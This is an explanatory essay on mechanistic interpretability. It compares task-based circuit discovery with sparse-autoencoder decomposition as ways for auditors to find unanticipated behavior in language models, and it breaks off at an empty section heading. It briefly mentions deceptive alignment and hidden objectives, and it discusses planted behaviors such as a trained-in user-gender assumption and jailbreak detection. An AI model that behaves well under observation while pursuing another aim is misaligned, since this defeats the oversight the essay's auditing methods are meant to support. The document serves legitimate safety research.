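# Chosen-task circuit studies and unsupervised decomposition as ways to find unanticipated safety-relevant behavior in neural networks

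## Circuits, features and two directions of study

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training rather than choosing them directly, and they usually cannot tell from the weights how the finished network works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They argue that the gap matters for safety because measures that rely on behavior alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim.

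Researchers look inside a network in two main ways. They can pick a behavior and trace the parts that produce it, or break the network's activity into units without picking a behavior first and examine what they find.

### Layers, activations and circuits

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the current numbers and adds it to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers produced inside the model as it processes a text are its activations, which change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

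GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behavior. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as part of a graph. The nodes are typically attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. The claim is tentative because the circuit researchers find depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and measure the fit.

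In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has to find the name that appears only once. The paper traces most of this behavior to 26 attention heads.

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches the component off and measures how the output changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value as a baseline. They instead used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the information about grammar and removed the information about which name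 occurred twice.

Activation patching swaps activity between inputs. It takes three runs:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, with all activations saved.
2. A corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, for example one with three different names.
3. A patched run, in which one component receives its activation from the other run while the rest of the model computes as normal.

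Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, and putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior.

Both kinds of test can mislead. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, other heads copied it instead, so a component that the model uses can look unnecessary. Patching can produce the opposite mistake. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, discuss a case in which a patch changed the model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the researchers intervened. The patch therefore did not identify the mechanism that the model ordinarily uses.

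### Why one neuron often serves several concepts

Heads and MLP blocks are large units, and a single one may do many things. Individual neurons are a smaller unit to study, and early researchers who inspected them by hand found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation, as Barez and colleagues recount. But neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

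The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and collaborators developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of a neuron of its own.

For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, A, B and C, if they have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron contributes to all three directions, so anyone who studies it alone sees a polysemantic neuron. If a text contains concept A at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Projecting this activation onto each direction gives 2 for A and −1 for both B and C. Discarding the negative values leaves only A, at the correct strength.

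The measurement becomes inaccurate when two concepts occur together. With A and B both at strength 2, the activation is about (1, 1.73), and the same measurement gives 1 for each of them, half the true value. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are present at once. Text mostly meets this condition because a sentence touches on very few of the subjects a model has learned about. Larger layers can also represent far more concepts than the example suggests. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

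*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares a polysemantic model to a compressed version of a larger network in which every neuron stands for one concept. This account of superposition remains a hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) think it is unclear whether superposition is fundamentally valid or merely useful in practice.

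### How a sparse autoencoder responds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo the compression. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from z. Each entry in z is the value of one feature, the unit of the decomposition, and each feature has its own direction in the decoder. The rebuilt activation, x̂, is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant offset in most designs.

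Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a standard form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the real one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of all the feature values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

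Suppose that training has already found the three directions in the example above, and that λ is 0.1. The SAE could account for the activation (2, 0) in several ways:

| Values of features A, B, C | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.0000 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0.5000 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.2000 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 0.1975 |

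Two of the accounts reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the correct one, which has a single active feature. In the last row, the loss is slightly lower still when feature A is 1.95 instead of 2, so the penalty has the side effect of shrinking feature values as well as reducing how many features are active. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values for each input.

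Nobody knows the right directions beforehand, so training finds them by lowering the average loss over a very large number of activations. Because the loss formula doesn't include any concepts, the features have no labels at first. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and proposes what they have in common. Researchers have found features for Arabic text, citations in scientific papers and the Golden Gate Bridge in this way.

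Such a label is a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah and colleagues stress, and needs testing on new examples, including near misses. They also distinguish what the loss optimizes from what the researcher wants to find. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity. A feature can serve both, and even have a sensible label, without matching a variable that the model uses in its own computation.

A transcoder has the same sparse design, but it takes an MLP block's input and learns to reproduce the block's output. Because it approximates the block's computation, researchers can use it to trace connections between features through the block, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

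### What the investigator fixes in advance

The difference between the two approaches lies in what the investigator has to decide before looking.

A task-based circuit study starts by choosing a behavior, a dataset and a metric. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC algorithm to automate much of the patching, describes the first step of the common workflow as "pin down a behavior using a metric and data set". Wang and colleagues studied how a model chooses the right name. Their dataset consisted of sentences built from 15 templates, and their main metric was the gap between the model's scores for the two names. They could start searching for components only after making these choices. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this first step relies on human concepts, since people decide what counts as the task.

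In unsupervised decomposition, the researcher sets only a general rule, such as "rebuild the activations from few features". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasizes that the method needs only unlabelled activations. Peng and colleagues distinguish some tasks in which a concept is an input, which the researcher specifies and then acts on, from decomposition, in which the concepts are outputs.

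Decomposition removes the need to name the concept or behavior in advance, but someone must still choose the layer, the number of features and the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) warn more generally that research without an explicit theory still carries assumptions, and that these mislead most easily when nobody examines them.

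Some investigations combine the two directions. The nodes of a circuit can be SAE features instead of attention heads. To make an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another on a single prompt, researchers choose the prompt but don't propose a mechanism in advance.

### Rival uses of "top-down" and "bottom-up"

Many authors describe interpretability research as "top-down" or "bottom-up", but they do not agree on what the words mean.

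In one widespread usage, all circuit work is bottom-up. *Representation Engineering* (2023) contrasts mechanistic interpretability, which builds upward from small mechanisms, with its own top-down method of reading representations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the same division, as do *UniCog* (2026) and *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026). Vilas and colleagues likewise link "top-down" to work that maps predefined concepts onto components. A clear example is probing, in which researchers train a classifier on labeled examples to detect a chosen concept in a model's activations. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classes probing as top-down because "we know in advance what we are looking for". By that reasoning, a circuit study also has a top-down element, since researchers choose the behavior in advance.

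Davies and Khakzar put circuit discovery on the top-down side. They wrote in 2024 that every circuit identified so far in a real-world language model had required researchers to specify a full algorithm before they could find it. This seems too strong for automated searches like ACDC, which need a metric and a dataset but no algorithm. These searches are still top-down in a narrower sense, because somebody has to choose the behavior.

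Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use "top-down" and "bottom-up" for a choice that arises after the task is fixed. Their top-down researcher proposes candidate algorithms and tries to align them with the network, while their bottom-up researcher isolates a circuit and then interprets it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls much the same pair "what-then-where" and "where-then-what", which are less ambiguous names.

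Below, "top-down" means task-based circuit study, whether or not the researcher has an algorithm in mind, and "bottom-up" means unsupervised decomposition. Both of Sun and Toneva's strategies are therefore top-down. These definitions differ from the most common usage, but they separate methods by the decision that matters most to an auditor, which is whether to name a behavior before looking.

An auditor who begins with a behavior has already thought of that behavior, though the mechanism behind it may be surprising. Starting with a decomposition instead may produce millions of features, and the important one may be missing or never be examined. Which approach is better at finding what nobody thought to look for?

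## What it means for a behavior to be unanticipated

The answer depends on what the auditor failed to think of. Sometimes the behavior is familiar and only the mechanism behind it is a surprise. Sometimes the behavior itself is the surprise, although it occurs on inputs that somebody already runs. And sometimes the behavior occurs only on inputs that nobody has thought to run. One example of each:

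- Unexpected mechanism: a language model writing a rhyming couplet already represented a candidate rhyme word before it began the second line.
- Unexpected behavior on familiar inputs: a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered ordinary chat prompts with tables far more often than the stable version did.
- Behavior on untried inputs: a version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman gave almost no sign of this on ordinary chat prompts.

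The Gemini and Gemma examples come from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026). Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models. In the Gemini comparison, the share of replies with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, which anyone who compared enough replies could have noticed. The Gemma assumption was much harder to see. The researchers later found that only a few of their prompts could have elicited it, and that it rarely appeared even in replies to those.

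A finished couplet looks the same whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it, so an auditor has to look inside the model to find the mechanism. To find a new behavior on familiar inputs, the auditor has to read enough output. To find one on inputs nobody has tried, the auditor must either think of the right prompt or find some trace of the behavior in the activations on other prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the gender assumption, but they did not test this.

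Unsupervised decomposition does not remove the problem of untried inputs, because somebody still has to run texts through the model to see which features become active. An auditor could read the list of feature labels instead, but those labels also come from texts that somebody chose to run.

### Unanticipated by whom

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it is the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is commonplace. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline. Whether a behavior is unanticipated likewise depends on who the auditor is and what information they have at the time.

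A planted behavior can be unanticipated only by people who did not plant it. The people who trained the gender assumption into Gemma knew about it, and one of them, Bartosz Cywiński, also co-wrote the diffing comparison. Only the two search methods ran without information about it. Planting a behavior lets researchers score an audit, because they know the right answer, but somebody has to imagine the behavior first. Such an audit can therefore show that people find behaviors they did not personally expect, but it leaves open whether they would also find one that no builder had imagined.

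An auditor can also be partly informed. Knowing that a model has a hidden behavior helps the auditor find it, and a hint about the behavior's subject helps more.

In the Gemma test, both search methods also reported that the retrained model gave shorter and less detailed replies, some of them repetitive or incomplete. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training and did not count as finding the target, so a simple score would miss them. Because nobody had set out to produce them, they were, in the everyday sense, less anticipated than the behavior the test was about.

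### The argument from known and unknown concepts

If an unanticipated behavior is one that the auditor cannot name in advance, finding it requires a method that works without a named concept. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do this well, and that this explains why the published results on SAEs look so contradictory.

1. In the tasks where SAEs have lost to simpler methods, the researcher supplies the concept. The task might be to detect whether a text mentions dogs, to make a model less sycophantic, or to remove its knowledge of biological weapons.
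2. There are general reasons to expect SAEs to lose at such tasks. A rebuilt activation carries less information than the original, so a classifier has less to work with. Prompting is also a strong competitor, because developers train language models to follow instructions.
3. In the tasks where SAEs have done well, the researcher supplies a question and the concept is the answer. The question might be what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.
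4. There is a general reason for this success too. The number of possible concepts is far too large to search one by one. An SAE produces a list that is short enough to filter and precise enough to be informative. Had the "rabbit" feature responded to every animal, it could not have shown that the model was planning to write that particular word.

A position paper for the machine learning conference ICML concludes that the poor results are no reason to give up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for discovery.

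### Results when the researcher supplies the concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They also trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, which used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

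The comparison imitated a practitioner's choice of method. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods available and once with SAE probes added. With SAE probes added, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, reasoning that a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up noise. They tried training sets as small as two examples, heavily unbalanced classes and deliberately corrupted labels, but SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The probes also generalized worse to altered inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.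 It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. The study used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept. The detection test included near misses, such as a related word used in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which one low grade pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any grade of 0 makes the score 0.

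| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference-in-means is a simple method. It subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It beat the SAE at both tasks, even though the concepts all came from the labels of the SAE's own features, which gave the SAE an advantage.

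The last two rows of the table complicate the explanation in the second premise. Both results come from the same SAE, so the SAE lost the same information in both. But choosing the feature with labeled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the detection deficit therefore came from labels that described their features poorly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

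Poor feature descriptions are a problem for discovery too, perhaps a worse one. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no labeled examples for finding the right feature and has to rely on the descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with a score of 0.989, but it was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", which would give an auditor no reason to connect it with Italy.

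Better labels also help with steering, according to Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) in *Steering LLMs?* They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by subject, to match features to the tags that the features' activity best predicted. They kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA did in the AxBench study, though less well than prompting did. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs.

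### Google DeepMind's decision

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They had reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier.

The chosen task was to recognize harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Probes were trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks, scoring above 0.999. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training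 of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This experiment gives more support to the explanation that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information useful for recognizing unfamiliar attacks.

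Smith and colleagues based their decision on this experiment, the work of Kantamneni and Wu and their collaborators, a failed attempt to remove knowledge from a model, and known defects in SAE features. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they planned to keep using them as one tool among others. They had found SAEs helpful for debugging their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They were not sure they would have spotted this with linear probes alone.

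In an exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, one team member said that the early hopes for SAEs had been to find "unknown unknowns", to represent them crisply and to decompose a model completely. The team had tested the last two, and the first remained promising. Another view in the discussion was that most good uses of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses. But another contributor compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and questioned whether they generate better hypotheses than other techniques, such as black-box methods, which work with limited access to the model, or methods that don't require a large upfront investment.

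Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who both signed the DeepMind announcement, have since worked on that question in the diffing comparison they wrote with Kempf and colleagues.

### How well the distinction holds up

Peng and colleagues sorted the results into two groups after the results were known, so the fit between their distinction and the evidence is not a successful prediction. But they did not invent the distinction to defend SAEs, since Wu and colleagues had already noted in January 2025 that the supervised methods in their comparison require the concept to be specified in advance and SAEs do not. The DeepMind team made a similar distinction when it separated the hopes it had tested from the one it had not.

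The small number of positive cases is a more serious weakness. Peng and colleagues describe two at length. One is a study of how a language model plans rhymes and does arithmetic. Interventions on the model confirmed the planning result, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another method of discovery. The other case includes such a comparison. Movva and collaborators trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, selected the features that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and turned those features' labels into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. However, Movva is also one of the two lead authors of the position paper, and the study analyzed headlines and speeches rather than a model's behavior.

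In one of several shorter examples that Peng and colleagues mention, researchers used SAE features to compare two versions of the OLMo 2 language model and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Another example is more relevant to a safety auditor, because SAE features helped reveal that the human ratings used to train chatbots often favored toxic responses.

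Some evidence also involves both groups. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for flaws in their datasets without knowing what the flaws would be, so the concept was an output. One feature led them to grammatically wrong sentences that a well-known dataset had marked as correct. Another responded mainly to punctuation and led them to a dataset in which AI text was more likely to end with a period and human text with a space. But they then found that ordinary logistic regression exposed the same flaws. They still thought SAEs might have an advantage, because a single classifier gives one overall direction while a decomposition can separate several independent causes.

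The known-concept group also has exceptions. Peng and colleagues cite some positive results there and say they do not mean to rule out more. Their distinction is therefore better understood as a tendency than as a strict rule about where SAEs work.

Marks instead objects that the most valuable uses may fall between the two groups. He estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on cases where the auditor can name the concept but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might answer with what it represents as true, or with what it predicts the human believes. If the human is usually right, these answers will usually match, so it is hard to collect the labeled examples a probe would need to tell them apart. An auditor with a good decomposition might still find the relevant features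 and judge them by their meaning. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often in practice, given how much effort people could put into creating the data.

### Asking a language model instead

The obvious alternative to an SAE for discovering unknown behaviors is a language model that reads the outputs and suggests what is unusual about them. Kempf and colleagues compared the two directly.

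The researchers gave 1,000 real user prompts to two models and collected the replies. In the language-model method, a model listed the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a model summarize each group as one hypothesis, such as "the preview version uses more tables". They adapted the SAE method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They passed all the replies through a third model with an SAE attached, found the features that were active much more often for one model's replies than for the other's, and turned those into hypotheses.

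They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency was the share of prompts on which a judge, also a language model, found more of the behavior in one model's reply than in the other's. Its accuracy was the share of those prompts on which the difference was in the predicted direction. The two numbers can differ greatly. One pair was an ordinary model and a version that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the retrained version gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 prompts.

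The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, and other language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. They described their findings differently, however. The language-model method reported that Gemini's preview version used tables to organize information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which produce tables. Only the language-model method detected that the model trained on financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method was more explicit about an increase in mathematical notation in the Gemini preview.

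In Movva's study, by contrast, the SAE did better than prompting. The tasks may explain the different results. A language model can see the difference between two replies placed side by side, but a weak statistical pattern across thousands of headlines is hard to notice by reading. Neither study shows how many real differences go unnoticed, and Kempf and colleagues say their framework can evaluate only the hypotheses a method produces.

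Their test also made no use of the internal activity of the models under study, though access to that activity is what most distinguishes SAEs for an auditor. The SAE belonged to a third model that only read the replies. For surprising behavior on familiar inputs, the result suggests that auditors should try a language model first, since it needs no SAE and describes its findings in more useful terms. The result is much less relevant to unexpected mechanisms, which may not be detectable from the outputs.

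### Checking a discovery without the SAE

Peng and colleagues respond to the worry that SAE features are unreliable by arguing that a researcher no longer needs the feature once it has suggested a concept. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests attract more clicks, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests without using the feature, then measure the clicks. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines can still lead to a correct hypothesis, and a hypothesis from a misleading feature will fail this check. Detection and steering lack this check, so any fault in the feature affects the result.

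This is a strong reply to the concern about false discoveries, but it applies most easily to behavior that is visible in text. When the discovery is a mechanism, labeling texts is not enough, and the researcher has to intervene on the model, as in the rhyming study. The reply also doesn't address omissions. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, or the feature has the wrong label, the researcher won't know to check for it. Scientists who use an SAE to generate hypotheses can accept these omissions because they may need only a few good hypotheses, but an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe can't ignore them.

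### Exploratory experiments

The philosopher of science Friedrich Steinle uses the term "exploratory experimentation" for research that varies many conditions to find regularities, often before there is a theory to test or even a suitable set of concepts. One of his examples is Charles Dufay, who rubbed and electrified a wide range of materials in the 1730s and came to distinguish two kinds of electricity. Unsupervised decomposition has a similar aim, since its concepts are meant to come out of the investigation. Large-scale exploration can still disappoint. Vilas and colleagues recall that neuroscientists expected detailed maps of the brain's connections to explain its cognitive abilities, and that the maps fell short partly because a neural circuit rarely corresponds to a single ability.

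William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describe how scientists who take a system apart may find that they had misdescribed what it does, and then redefine the phenomenon they set out to explain. Researchers doing a chosen-task circuit study have to name a behavior at the start, but they may likewise have to revise their description of it once they have seen how the model produces it.

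## What a study of a chosen task can reveal

The indirect-object study of GPT-2 small shows how the description of a circuit can change. Wang and colleagues chose the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Other researchers have since studied the same task with newer methods and different prompts, and their results show both what the original study found unexpectedly and what it missed.

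### From a task to a circuit

Wang and colleagues worked largely by hand, tracing backward from the output. Automated methods now do most of the tracing. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the workflow that these methods share:

1. Choose a task. Researchers usually prefer a narrow one, because a vague behavior would produce a mix of circuits that is hard to interpret. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that explaining everything a model does on its training data has worked for some small models but is currently intractable for language models.
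2. Write prompts with known answers, and pair each one with a counterfactual prompt that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. For the example above, the counterfactual could end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the answer.
3. Score every connection between components on every pair of prompts, according to how much it affects the model's preference for the right answer.
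4. Average each connection's score over all the prompts.
5. Rank the connections and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target level of faithfulness on prompts held back for testing. The usual target is at least 80%.

The most direct way to get the scores in step 3 is to patch one connection at a time and rerun the model. But Llama-3.1-8B has on the order of a million connections, so most studies estimate the scores instead. Attribution patching multiplies the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If an activation differs by 0.5 between the prompts and the gradient is 2, the estimated effect is 1. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at one point can be unrepresentative.

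Step 2 limits which behaviors researchers can study. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, builds the pairs automatically by filling templates from a dataset and checking that both prompts have the same number of tokens. It leaves instruction-following out of discovery because it "has no natural contrastive pair". Many behaviors that worry auditors probably lack one too. It is easy to change which name is correct in a sentence, but much harder to write a minimal change that turns a reply serving a hidden objective into one that doesn't, or to reduce the difference to a single token. The toolkit does include two algorithms that need only the original prompts, so a circuit study without contrastive pairs is harder but still possible.

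### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model, using a model with no working circuit as the baseline. Rai and colleagues define it as:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, usually the average gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the counterfactual answer. G is the full model, and C is the circuit, which researchers run by ablating everything outside it. The empty circuit is ∅, in which every component's activation comes from the counterfactual prompt.

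Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" on average, so m(G) is 4. With counterfactual activations everywhere, the model scores "John" 2 points above "Mary", so the baseline m(∅) is −2. If the circuit on its own scores "Mary" 3.4 points above "John", its faithfulness is (3.4 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.9, which means it recovers 90% of the distance between the baseline and the full model.

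The value can fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit that preferred "Mary" by 4.6 points would score 1.1, because it would do the task better than the full model. This is not a sign of success, since the aim is to match the model. A circuit that preferred "John" by 3 points would score about −0.17, which is worse than the baseline.

Wang and colleagues left out the baseline, which gives the same result as the formula when m(∅) is 0. The full model's average gap between the names was 3.56, and their circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

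### The argument from the dataset

Automated searches don't require researchers to specify an algorithm, so they are not subject to Davies and Khakzar's objection that circuit discovery finds only algorithms specified beforehand. But they still require data, and a version of the objection based on data is harder to avoid.

Suppose a model recommended a particular company whenever a conversation mentioned money. None of the indirect-object templates mentions money, so the components responsible might stay inactive throughout the study. A component scores zero if it is inactive on both prompts of a pair, or equally active on both. Even a component that did respond could be missed, because the metric compares only two names. If the component raised the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, the gap between them would not change.

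Testing the circuit on held-out prompts would not reveal the components that produce the recommendation either. The prompts come from the same templates, so the circuit can reach a faithfulness of 1 without any of those components.

This argument seems correct about the search itself for behavior on inputs that nobody has tried. But on the inputs that the researchers did include, the search could still miss a mechanism or find one they had not expected. Understanding a mechanism might also help someone think of a new input to try.

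### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested the first of these possibilities on datasets that they knew involved more than one mechanism. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and ran ordinary circuit discovery on the mixture. The tasks included addition and entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to recall what a given box contains.

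The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each made of the top 5% of connections:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the model appears to handle the two tasks differently. But the search on a mixture of the tasks produced a single circuit that was faithful to both. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two existing mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not show this. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models and with other scoring methods.

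The averaging in step 4 explains why. Imagine a model with two connections, X and Y. In one dataset, half of the prompts use only X and give the scores (1, 0), while the other half use only Y and give (0, 1). In another dataset, every prompt uses both connections at half strength and gives (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the average alone cannot distinguish two separate mechanisms from one shared mechanism.

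When the proportions are unequal, the circuit may omit the rarer mechanism. If only 2 prompts in 100 use Y, its average score is 0.02, and it may rank too low to enter the circuit. Leaving it out would reduce average faithfulness by only about 2%, assuming the model is equally confident on all the prompts. Averaging can therefore merge a common second mechanism with the main one, and it can miss a rare one. Rai and colleagues warn that a search may only partially recover mechanisms that few examples use. This matters for safety because an auditor may care most about something a model does rarely.

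Rai and colleagues also looked for different mechanisms within a single task, since nobody would deliberately mix addition with entity binding. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that determined the answer. For example, they turned active sentences into passive ones or used three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others of the same kind. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation could explain.

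| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, and some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

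Entity binding contributes about three quarters of the pairs, so it largely determines the overall result. One-way transfer, the most common outcome, may mean that two mechanisms partly overlap, or that one variant requires everything the other does and a little more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Still, all 93 pairs with a failure show that a circuit can be faithful to the prompts a researcher chose but misleading about another version of what people would call the same task.

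### Grouping the prompts before the search

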